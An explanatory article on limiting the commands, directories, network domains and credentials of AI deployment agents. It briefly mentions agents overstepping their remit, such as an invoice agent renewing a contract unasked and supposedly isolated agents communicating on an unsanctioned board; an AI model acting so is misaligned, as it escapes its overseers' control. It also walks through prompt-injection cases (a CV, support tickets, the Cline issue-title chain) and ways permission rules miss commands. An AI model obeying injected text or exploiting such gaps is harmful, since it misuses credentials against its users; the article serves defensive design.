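# Single-purpose AI agents for software deployment: limiting commands, directories and network domains

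## What is a single-purpose agent, and what does it mean to scope one?

A single-purpose agent is an AI agent that an organisation sets up for one function, with its own permissions, credentials and stored state. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a command-line shell, and reading the results. Companies now use agents to release software, answer customers and query business data. A company can give all this work to one agent with wide access, or split it among several agents with narrow access. Scoping an agent means setting what it can run, change and contact. A deployment agent is a single-purpose agent that releases software to test or live systems, or rolls a release back. "Deployment" here means moving a new version of a program onto the machines that run it, not putting an AI model into use.

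### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to release version 4.2 of a billing service to the test environment, a copy of the live system that customers never see. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here it calls the shell with the command that checks the build. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The build has passed, so the model makes another tool call, this time for a command that contacts the deployment service, the system that installs new versions. That command sends a credential, a token or key that gives its holder authority in another system. The service accepts the credential, installs the version and returns a status, and the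 model writes the developer a short report.

The model itself never executes anything. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which an application's developers specify the available operations, the model determines when and how to call them, and ordinary code carries them out. Scoping relies on this arrangement, because a conventional program that can block an operation always stands between the model's output and any effect on the world.

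*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. In the billing release, they are the model, the developer, the harness and the deployment service. The service receives a valid credential but not the developer's original instruction, so if the model had written "live" where the developer wrote "test", the service might well have accepted the request with the same credential.

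### Mistakes and prompt injection

A slip of that kind is the simpler of the two ways an agent does harm. In March 2026, Anthropic gave an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel lines of work on the same code, and the agent went on to list the remote branches, which are on a server rather than the user's machine. The agent had read a vague request too broadly, and no attacker was involved.

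The other way is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiting system. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so when it should only have scored the CV. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing to mark the CV as data. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which programmers fixed by separating commands from data. David C doubts that there will ever be a comparable fix for language models.

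A deployment agent reads a lot of text written by other people, including commit messages, build logs and third-party package documentation, and any of it can contain such a sentence. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a worked example in which text in a code repository includes instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison named accidental damage and prompt injection as the two safety problems to solve. He worries more about injection.

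Anthropic's longer list of causes separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes and adds the case of a model that pursues a goal of its own. Its answer to every cause is to block the action, because a limit on an action applies whatever the model's reason for requesting it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply this reasoning to tools. If an agent doesn't have a dangerous tool, no injected instruction, hallucinated plan or single wrong step can trigger it.

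A single limit protects against both accidents and attacks only if no rewording of the request can get around it, because attackers search for gaps. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) noted in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a safeguard a user can deliberately bypass may be very good at preventing mistakes and still have little value as protection.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

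In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from attackers. They added that fewer privileges mean fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. They also advised designers to start from no access and list what to permit, which is now called an allowlist. A missing allowlist entry blocks a legitimate action and somebody soon complains, whereas a missing entry in a list of forbidden actions lets the action through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

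Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given a compiler the right to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no authority over that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities separate. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

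An agent that holds a release credential while reading a stranger's commit message is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, but its problem is harder to fix. In Hardy's repair, the user gives the compiler a right to write one particular file, and the compiler uses that right for the debugging output and its own right for the statistics. A language model has no dependable way to record whose authority a given sentence carries. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of any tool the model can call.

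### Why agents strain least privilege

Applying least privilege requires knowing what a job needs. For a conventional program, this is usually possible. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Android app, which performs a fixed set of tasks. Its developer picks permissions from a list, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, because it puts together many different programs as it runs, each in response to a request in ordinary language.

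Their example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. For that task, the agent should be able to open the issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write in the comment box. The minimum permissions differ for each request, and nobody knows them until the request arrives. Software could try to work them out from each request, but people describe tasks loosely, and by the second request the agent's context already contains outside text that may be hostile.

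Giving an agent a single purpose partly solves this problem. A deployment agent repeatedly checks builds, releases versions, rolls them back and reports, so an administrator can list its needs in advance almost as the Android developer does. The list will still permit more than any particular task needs, because it has to cover everything the function ever requires. An agent that is only releasing to the test environment, for example, can also roll versions back. There are other reasons to keep agents separate, mostly to do with what each one reads.

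### Three limits and a fourth source of power

Scoping a deployment agent mostly means setting three limits on the machine where it works. A limit on commands determines which programs the agent may start, and with what arguments. A limit on writable directories determines where those programs may create, change or delete files. A limit on network domains determines which outside hosts they may contact.

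Credentials are a fourth source of power, because they determine what the agent can do in the systems it reaches. A permitted command that writes nothing to disk and contacts only a permitted domain can still delete a live service if the credential it sends allows deletion.

### Where a limit can sit

If the company wants to keep its agent out of the live environment, it can set that limit in four places. Only one of these, the instruction in the prompt, relies on the model to follow it.

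An instruction never to release to live systems is quick to write and may well work most of the time, but it works only if the model follows it. Anthropic states in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that instructions in a prompt, or in the project file where users keep standing instructions, shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. Christodorescu and colleagues object more generally that a model's behaviour is probabilistic, so a guard that correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1 per cent to exploit. Much the same holds for a second model that reviews the first one's actions. OpenAI treats such reviews as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

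The company can instead write a permission rule. The harness checks the rule before a tool call runs, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. The model cannot override the result because code outside the model enforces it. However, the rule examines only the wording of the request. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a command covers the form in which Claude usually writes it, and that the same program can get past the rule if it is started in a different form. Anthropic does not regard such a rule as a security boundary around the program.

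A sandbox is a lower-level boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a running process can reach. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a guide to the sandbox in Claude Code, that boundary holds whatever the model chose to run, even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests. The build check in the billing release could easily be such a command. A project's build scripts can do nearly anything, and a rule that permits the check permits everything those scripts do, including a recently added step that contacts the live system. A sandbox with no route to the live system still stops that step. A harness does not provide this isolation by itself. OpenAI points out that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and the controls around it.

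The last place is the target system, here the deployment service. If the agent's credential covers only the test environment, the service rejects a request for the live one, no matter which program or machine sent it. OpenAI recommends putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and the target system is the closest point. But this control also has a gap, because the service checks the request against the credential and not against the task. OpenAI describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for a renewal so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

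### Reach and blast radius

Because an agent's limits are set in several places, each with its own gaps, a company needs a way to state what the agent can still do. OpenAI's guide, published in August 2026, distinguishes three things. The *reachable surface* is the systems and data the agent can get at, what it can do there, and where it can send things, before counting any controls. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible after the company enforces its controls. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. "Blast radius" on its own normally means the effective blast radius. Only enforced controls count towards it, so adding a sentence to the prompt does not make it smaller.

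The three can differ widely. Suppose the billing agent's credential covers both environments, but the deployment service holds every live release until a person approves it. The reachable surface includes the live system. The maximum completed effect does not, because the worst the agent can do unaided is wreck the test environment or leak source code through a domain it may contact, whichever is more serious for the company. The blast radius includes both of those harms, plus a bad live release that a hurried reviewer approves. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits what the agent can send that way, but it has already read the sensitive records, and they may leave by some other permitted path.

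The third definition depends on the decision being independent. Saltzer and Schroeder also had a principle for this, separation of privilege, which they illustrated with a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. An agent that can approve its own releases, or edit the rule that requires approval, removes that protection.

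For many agents, administrators can require a second approval before any action that matters. OpenAI's coding agent may propose a fix but may not merge it, so a harmful proposal does not change the running system by itself. A deployment agent cannot be limited in quite the same way, because its job is to change running systems. Its administrators can remove the powers it does not need for releasing software and require a person to approve each live release, but the agent must keep the power to release.

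## Why separate deployment from support and analytics?

An agent that serves several functions holds every permission that any of them needs. Suppose the company with the billing service connects one agent to its support inbox, its business database and its release tools. The agent can then send replies, run queries and release software at any time, even while reading an email from a stranger. The stranger has no account on the deployment service and cannot contact it, but the email enters the context from which the model produces its next tool call, and the release command is one of the available tools.

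A separate support agent can't carry out an injected instruction to release software, because it has no release tool and no credential that the deployment service accepts. Separation also limits the effects of mistakes. If a customer writes "please take the old version down" about a help page and the support agent misreads the request, it can't remove a version of the live software.

### Counting the paths

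An invented example shows how quickly the union grows.

| Function | Input channels | Actions | Input-to-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 2 (email, chat) | 2 (send a reply, issue a refund) | 4 |
| Analytics | 1 (database records) | 1 (run a query) | 1 |
| Deployment | 1 (repository and build logs) | 3 (release to test, release to live, roll back) | 3 |

If one agent does all this work, text from any of the four channels can influence any of the six actions, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 channel-action pairs. Splitting the work among three agents leaves 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. The 16 pairs this removes all connect one function's input to another function's action, and six of them connect a customer's message to a release or a rollback.

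The number of input-action pairs for a shared agent is its total inputs multiplied by its total actions. With separate agents, each function's inputs are multiplied only by its own actions, and the results are added together. The gap widens with every function the company adds. A fourth function with one input and one action would raise the shared agent's count from 24 to 35, and the separate agents' combined count from 8 to 9.

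Going from 24 paths to 8 does not mean a company has cut its risk by two-thirds, because the count gives an unwanted refund the same weight as a forged live release and leaves out how often anyone tries either or how often the model complies. If most of the danger comes through build logs, most of it remains after the split, because all three deployment pairs are still there. The count also assumes that text can travel from one function to another only through an agent's context, which is often false.

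### A support ticket and a database

In 2025 a team at General Analysis demonstrated how a customer's message can lead to a database query. In its scenario, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent reaches the database through a connector from Supabase, a database provider. Willison (2025) explains that the connector gives the agent a role that bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. One ticket contains instructions addressed to the agent, which reads them and may run them as queries. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how the instructions direct the agent to pull private data and write it back into a text field that the attacker can see.

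This was a demonstration, not a recorded theft. It does show that sound database rules can fail to help, because they would have stopped the customer but the agent making the request was exempt from them. Willison notes that a single connector supplied everything a data thief needs: private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. OpenAI recommends testing an agent's capabilities in combination for the same reason.

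Cursor's agent was a developer's tool, but it read support tickets during one request because a developer asked it to. So the separation has to limit what each agent reads as well as what it can do, or an employee can undo it by asking an ordinary question.

Supabase now recommends a read-only mode by default, in which the connector queries the database as a user that cannot write. It also lets customers switch off whole groups of tools. In the demonstration, read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing back to the ticket. The agent could still have read the private data and leaked it through any other outgoing channel.

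### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent available as an editor extension or a command-line program. Its maintainers host the code on GitHub and use GitHub Actions to run automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in the project. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue, a bug report or request that any GitHub user can file, and wrote a first response. Other workflows published new versions of Cline, so the project had already separated support from release, at least nominally.

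The limit on commands failed first. Sorting issues takes little more than reading files and posting comments, but the workflow also gave the agent a shell and the tools to write and edit files. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the prompt. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan reports that, in tests on a copy of the project, a crafted title led the agent to install Khan's chosen package in every attempt. A package can run a script during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the code before it ran. The attacker's program can then keep running inside the workflow without the model.

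At this point, the limit on the workflow's credentials worked. According to Cline's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Khan found only one secret directly exposed, the key for Anthropic's model service. The publishing credentials belonged to other workflows.

The GitHub Actions cache connected the two sides. It saves workflows from downloading the same packages on every run, and any workflow on a project's main branch can read and write it, even if the workflow's definition never mentions a cache. Nobody can overwrite an existing entry, and the triage workflow didn't have permission to delete one. However, on 20 November 2025 GitHub had begun to discard old entries as soon as a cache exceeded 10 gigabytes. An attacker could therefore overfill the cache, wait for GitHub to discard the legitimate entries,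 and save altered ones under the same names.

Each night at about 2 a.m. UTC, another workflow published a test version of Cline. It had access to the publishing credentials and loaded packages from this cache. Nothing separated the release job from files that a less trusted job could write, so an attacker's code restored from the cache would run with access to those credentials.

The workflow for live releases did not use the cache, which should have limited the damage to test versions. But the test credentials were as powerful as the live ones. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its test and live versions under the same publisher. npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, can tie a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions. Cline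 later told Khan that live releases had required a maintainer's approval. However, that requirement was part of the workflow, and someone with the token could publish to npm without running it.

The last failure was in Cline's response to the vulnerability report. Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up three times, received only a ticket number and went public on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began to replace its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan explains that the team checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

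At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change, apart from the version number, was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the machines of people who installed Cline. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token. Rizwan reports that no user data leaked and that the editor extensions and source code were untouched. The harm was small because the intruder chose to install OpenClaw; the same script could have installed something that steals passwords. The security company Socket, in a report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, put the package's downloads at around 90,000 a week.

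Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained Cline's token, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Rizwan describes only what an attacker could have done. Khan found odd failures in the nightly workflows between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published earlier. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but not a certain one. Willison (2026) presents the chain as the way Cline was breached, while the AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly". The case is therefore solid evidence that a path from an issue title to a live release existed and that someone misused a token reachable through it, but only circumstantial evidence that they obtained the token that way.

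Cline removed the triage agent, stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived npm tokens with short-lived ones that npm grants to a particular workflow run. Short-lived tokens would not have been enough by themselves. In May 2026, attackers published 84 altered versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). TanStack traced the breach to a poisoned GitHub Actions cache and a short-lived token that the attackers read from the memory of the build process. They stole no stored npm token, and the reported attack involved no prompt injection.

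### What has to be separate

Cline's triage and release workflows had different permissions and ran at different times, but a cache still connected them. A company that splits its agents therefore has to check everything they might share: the process they run in, the identity they present to other systems, their credentials, their memory, and any cache or directory that one agent can write to and another reads.

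Coding tools make it easy to create agents that look separate but share a sandbox. In Claude Code, a user can define a subagent by writing a short file with a name, a description and a prompt. The subagent does a side task in its own context and returns the result. One file might define a "deployer" and another a "support" helper. Anthropic states that subagents run in the same process as the session that started them and use the same sandbox configuration. A new name and prompt therefore add no operating-system boundary, and the deployer's shell commands can write to the same directories and contact the same domains as the support helper's.

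Much of the permission system covers the whole session as well. A rule that blocks one command, such as the one for pushing code, applies to the main conversation and every subagent, while a subagent's own block list can only remove the shell entirely. If the main conversation runs in a mode that skips permission prompts, the subagent does too and ignores its own setting, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the user approves a background subagent's permission request for the rest of the session, the approval applies to everything in the session.

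Subagents are still useful. A user can give one a shorter list of tools, or attach a script that checks each shell command before it runs, for instance to allow only read-only database queries. Separate contexts also keep a hundred support tickets out of the main conversation. But the support subagent returns its summary to that conversation, and if the conversation can call the deployer, a customer's sentence that survives the summary could again trigger a release. A shorter tool list may also restrict a subagent less than the user expects. In Anthropic's own example, a subagent without the editing tools can still change files through its shell.

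Giving each agent its own session helps because each session runs as a separate process, but two sessions under one user account on one machine may still share too much. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. A support session could therefore read the token that the deployment session uses. Separate machines or containers (packaged environments with their own view of the file system) prevent this, provided that each holds only its own agent's files.

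OpenAI advises giving each agent an identity distinct from those of employees, and avoiding shared credentials. If the support agent and the deployment agent both sign in as "automation", the deployment service cannot accept one and refuse the other, and after an incident its log will not show which of them acted. Separate credentials also need different permissions. Using different tokens for Cline's test and live releases would not have made them safer, because either token could publish a live version.

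Some agents keep notes that carry text from one conversation into later ones, and OpenAI lists poisoning these notes among the attacks to test for. In Claude Code, a subagent with memory switched on starts each conversation with up to 200 lines of its notes in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. If a support agent and a deployment agent share notes, a sentence from Monday's ticket can be among the deployment agent's instructions on Friday. Anthropic documents that switching memory on also gives the subagent tools to write and edit files, so a subagent meant only to read files can also change them.

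Caches and writable directories are easy to overlook as channels between agents because nobody sets them up for communication. Working with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Khan recommends that no release workflow with publishing credentials use a cache, because the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time. More generally, a deployment agent should not load code or instructions from anywhere that a less trusted agent can write.

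### When separate agents ask each other for help

Even agents with nothing in common may need to cooperate, and an agent that lacks a permission can ask one that has it to act on its behalf. If agents can do this freely, separating them achieves much less than one would expect from the count of pairs.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a confused deputy failure, which can occur when agents can pass tasks to one another and the receiving agent treats the request as legitimate. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who authorises a coordinating agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message in the inbox asks for a payment. The coordinator passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the finance agent's tool sends it to the payment service with a valid credential. The service can confirm who is calling,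 but the call doesn't show that the request came from an email.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment on AIOS, a platform that runs several agents side by side. A search agent, built to be hostile, answered each query and also broadcast a request to unlock the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but a smart-lock agent on the same platform received the message and called its unlocking tool. According to the paper, a prompt injection can set off the same attack, so the first agent need not be hostile.

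Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before anyone exploits them. Parisel argues that companies miss what several agents can do together because they review permissions one agent at a time. The proposed model links two agents if one can write a resource that the other reads, or if they can message each other. Messaging links run in both directions, even when only one agent assigns tasks, because the reply can influence the agent that receives it. For example, if the deployment agent asks the support agent whether customers are complaining about version 4.2, the reply may well quote a customer.

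Not every link counts. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with large divisions near the root and single resources as the leaves, and defines the distance between two actions as

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for their sensitivity. With F at 1.75, two actions inside the same small finance unit (D = 3) are 1.75/128, or about 0.014, apart. An action in finance and one in engineering, which meet only at D = 1, are 1.75/8, or about 0.219, apart. The security team picks a threshold. For agents that share a resource, the model draws an arrow from writer to reader if the greatest distance between anything the writer can write and anything the reader can read reaches that threshold. An agent's "effective autonomy" is then everything it may do itself, plus everything that any agent it can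 reach along the arrows may do.

In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests access and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent cannot approve its own request, but it can write to the queue of evidence that the deciding agent reads. It also has a permission in finance, while the deciding agent has one in engineering. The distance between them is therefore 0.219, which equals the threshold Parisel chose for drawing an arrow in the model. Parisel calls this decision manipulation, because an agent has influence over the one that rules on its access. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately could easily approve both.

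The model is a screening tool, and Parisel states that an arrow does not prove that data flows or that an attack would succeed. The model can also miss one agent's influence over another, because it measures only how far apart their permissions are. If both agents in the example had worked only inside finance, the distance would have been at most about 0.055 and the model would have drawn no arrow, even though the requesting agent would still have been writing the evidence.

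In the worst case, the billing company's three agents can all message one another and every link passes the threshold. Each agent's effective autonomy then covers all six actions, and the count returns to 24. Splitting the agents still helps because ordinary code can inspect a request from one agent to another, whereas in a shared agent nothing checks a customer's message before the agent chooses a tool.

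There is some debate about what that code should enforce. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would limit a delegated request to the intersection, rather than the union, of the permissions held along the chain. The billing company's support agent may reply to customers and issue refunds, while its deployment agent may release software and roll it back. These permissions don't overlap, so a support agent's request for a rollback would carry no authority. This is safe, but a person has to start the rollback when customers discover a release that really is broken.

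*CAPMAS* (2026) puts a similar rule into the credential itself. Software outside the model works out which permissions a request needs and issues a token for those alone. Agents can narrow the token before passing it on but cannot widen it. On a system with more than 3,100 operations, the software picked exactly the right set of permissions over 90 per cent of the time. It also removed 99.5 per cent of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had by inheriting all of the user's permissions. An error rate of nearly one in ten is tolerable for looking up a record but rather high for live releases. The token also helps only if the receiving agent acts with it. If the deployment agent instead uses a powerful credential of its own on request, it has the same problem as Hardy's compiler.

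Restricting what agents can send each other is a cruder remedy, but it may serve a small company better. If the support agent can pass on only a version number and a severity rating from 1 to 5, a customer's wording cannot reach the deployment agent. A false alarm still can, so the severity rating should prompt an investigation, not a rollback.

### Writing code and releasing it

Deployment is more closely related to writing the software than to support or analytics. A coding agent reads issues, documentation and other people's code. If it can also deploy, a sentence in an issue can lead it to change the program and release the new version, with no independent decision in between. OpenAI's guide therefore advises that an agent able to propose a change should not automatically be able to deploy it. With the roles separated, the coding agent submits a change, a person or an independent check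 accepts it into the main branch, and the deployment agent releases only what is in that branch.

The deployment agent must not do other agents' work either. If it can edit source code, it may respond to a failed build by patching the program and releasing the patch without review. It should report the failure and leave the repair to the coding agent.

A project's automation can also accidentally let anyone who can push code publish it. On 9 September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of a small npm package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the intruder could already push code to the main branch. They changed three lines so that any push would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. npm accepted whatever that workflow built,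 so permission to push code was enough to publish the package.

CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, suspects that the intruder got in through a developer's infected machine, and the report describes no AI agent in the attack. But a coding agent that can push to the main branch and edit workflow files has the same two powers as the intruder, even if its tool list includes no release command. The coding agent should therefore be unable to change the files that define a release, and any change to them should need separate approval. The deployment agent also needs proof that someone other than the author approved the commit a package was built from. The malicious version carried a valid provenance record, a signed statement of which workflow built it and from which commit, because the project's own workflow had built it. A deployment agent that checked only for such a record would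 have accepted the package.

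## How are commands limited, and what do the rules miss?

An agent with an unrestricted shell can do anything that the account it runs under can do. GitHub warns users of Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, about this, citing examples such as installing packages, deleting files and pushing code. A deployment agent needs only a small part of this access, and the usual way to limit it is with permission rules based on text patterns.

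### One command, step by step

Suppose the billing company's deployment service comes with a command-line program called `shipper` (an invented name). The deployment agent runs in Claude Code under three rules:

- deny `shipper delete *`
- ask a person about `shipper release * --env live`
- allow `shipper release billing *`

The star stands for any text, including spaces. To release version 4.2 to the test environment, the model writes `cd billing && timeout 300 shipper release billing 4.2 --env test`.

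Claude Code first splits the line at `&&`, which tells the shell to run the second command if the first succeeds. It also splits at semicolons, pipes, line breaks and a few other operators. Each part needs its own permission, so the agent can't run an unapproved command by attaching it to an approved one. The first part, `cd billing`, only moves into a directory. Claude Code treats it as one of its built-in read-only commands, which run without a prompt, as long as the directory is inside the agent's working directory.

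The harness then removes known wrappers from the second part. For example, `timeout 300` stops a program after 300 seconds but doesn't otherwise change what the program does, so the harness drops it and compares the rest with the rules. The list of wrappers is short and users can't change it.

A command can also begin by setting an environment variable, a value that the program reads when it starts. The harness matches deny and ask rules regardless of which variables come first, but it matches an allow rule only if the variables are on a list of known-safe ones. This restriction is sensible because a variable could point `shipper` at a different server.

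Finally, the harness checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Only the allow rule matches this command, so the release goes ahead. If no rule had matched, the outcome would have depended on the session's permission mode. Manual mode asks a person, auto mode passes the action to a classifier, and `dontAsk` mode, the natural choice for an agent that runs unattended, refuses it.

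Deny and ask rules apply even to a command nested inside a loop or another command. But some lines are too complicated for Claude Code to parse fully. It doesn't treat these lines as read-only, and in Manual mode it asks for approval.

### Why a narrow permission can't override a broad refusal

Anthropic illustrates the order with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud. If one rule denies `aws *` and another allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files, the harness blocks the listing. It checks the deny rule first and stops there, even though the allow rule is more specific. Likewise, a broad ask rule triggers a prompt even when a narrower allow rule matches.

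The billing company therefore can't deny `shipper *` and then permit `shipper status` as an exception. It has to leave out the broad deny rule, allow the few subcommands the agent needs, and choose a mode that refuses everything else.

Rules can come from the company, the user and the project, and a deny rule from any of them overrides even a more specific allow rule. This is inconvenient, but it stops developers from using a project's rules to cancel a company-wide deny rule. An administrator can also make the company's managed settings the only source of permission rules. The harness then ignores any rule that a developer saved by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt.

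A mod, an add-on that can approve or refuse tool calls, can override a deny rule if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Unattended deployment agents that run on an API key meet the second condition, because an API key doesn't count as such a login. Their administrators should install managed settings, or at least avoid installing mods.

Other products use much the same order. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies the strictest decision among all matching rules, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. The code editor Zed checks a few built-in prohibitions first, then deny, confirm and allow rules, and uses a default if none match, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*. Visual Studio Code differs because its strictest setting doesn't block a command. Users mark commands `true` or `false`, and `false` takes precedence, but it only requires approval,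 according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. If a company copied its deny rules across as `false` rules, users would be asked to approve commands that the company meant to block.

Turning on a sandbox can also change how command rules apply. By default, Claude Code lets most sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, because the sandbox already limits their effects. Specific ask rules still apply, but a command that appears on no list may run without a prompt. An administrator who wants both the sandbox and the usual command rules to limit the agent has to turn off this automatic approval. Microsoft documents similar behavior in Copilot sessions, where the software can approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it evaluates the rules, even if a `false` rule matches.

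### What a wildcard adds

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published some of the rules that its own staff use with Codex. One covers `kubectl`, the command-line program for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The rule allows three read-only subcommands, `get`, `describe` and `logs`. A rule allowing all of `kubectl` would also permit subcommands that delete services, change their configuration and run other programs inside them. Even under the narrow rule, the agent can use `kubectl get` to retrieve stored passwords if its credential allows it.

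In OpenAI's Codex, rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox, so an allowed command runs without the sandbox's protection. An administrator should therefore keep the allow list shorter than a list of everything the agent may run.

In Claude Code, the words before the first star in a rule mostly determine which commands it allows. `git log *` allows one subcommand of the version-control program git, while `git *` allows all of them. A star before the subcommand can allow more than the user expects. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `git * main` in a sample allow list and noted that it matches both merging the main branch and pushing to it. A deny rule in the sample blocked the push. By November, Claude Code was warning users at startup about allow rules like this. Anthropic now explains that the star also matches an option that makes git run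 any program the caller chooses.

The billing company's rules have a similar flaw. The allow rule, `shipper release billing *`, covers both test and live releases, and the ask rule is supposed to require approval for the live ones. But the ask rule matches only if `--env live` comes at the end of the command. Even if nobody is attacking the agent, the model could put the environment before the version number. Then only the allow rule would match, and version 4.2 would go live without approval.

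Dropping the broad allow rule and permitting only `shipper release billing * --env test` would be safer. A live release with its arguments in an unusual order would then match nothing, and the harness would refuse it. The rule still wouldn't limit the star to version numbers, because a star matches any text, including extra options. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments fragile. Its example is a rule meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub, which fails to match if an option comes before the address or the address is in a variable.

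Codex compares a command with a rule argument by argument, which avoids some confusion over spacing, but it checks only the start of the command, and any arguments can follow. To catch badly written rules, an administrator can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the rule. For `shipper`, those examples should include a live release with its arguments in each plausible order.

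### Matching text and limiting effects

A rule compares text, but the harm comes from what a program does, and better patterns would not change that. For example, Anthropic documents that a rule against `git push` doesn't match if an option comes between the two words. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". It warns that its parser may miss some subcommands and that it reads commands for the zsh and fish shells with a grammar written for a different shell, bash.

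A second group of gaps comes from programs that start other programs, such as environment runners, which set up the tools a project needs and then run whatever command follows. Claude Code removes `timeout` from a command before checking it against the rules, but it doesn't remove environment runners, so an allow rule for `devbox run *` permits any command placed after `run`. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

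That advice doesn't help with interpreters, build scripts and task runners, because the inner commands are in a file, not on the command line. If the company allows `npm run release`, npm looks up "release" in the project's files and runs what it finds. If someone changes that entry, the harness will still approve the same command, even though it now does something different. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore change what the rule permits, which is another reason not to let the deployment agent edit source code.

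Anthropic has closed some of these gaps. A rule for `find *`, which searches for files, no longer approves a search that also deletes what it finds. A single command line that moves into another directory and runs git there now triggers a permission prompt, because git can execute scripts stored in that directory. These fixes help, but each covers a case that somebody had already noticed, so the sandbox is still needed for the cases the rules miss.

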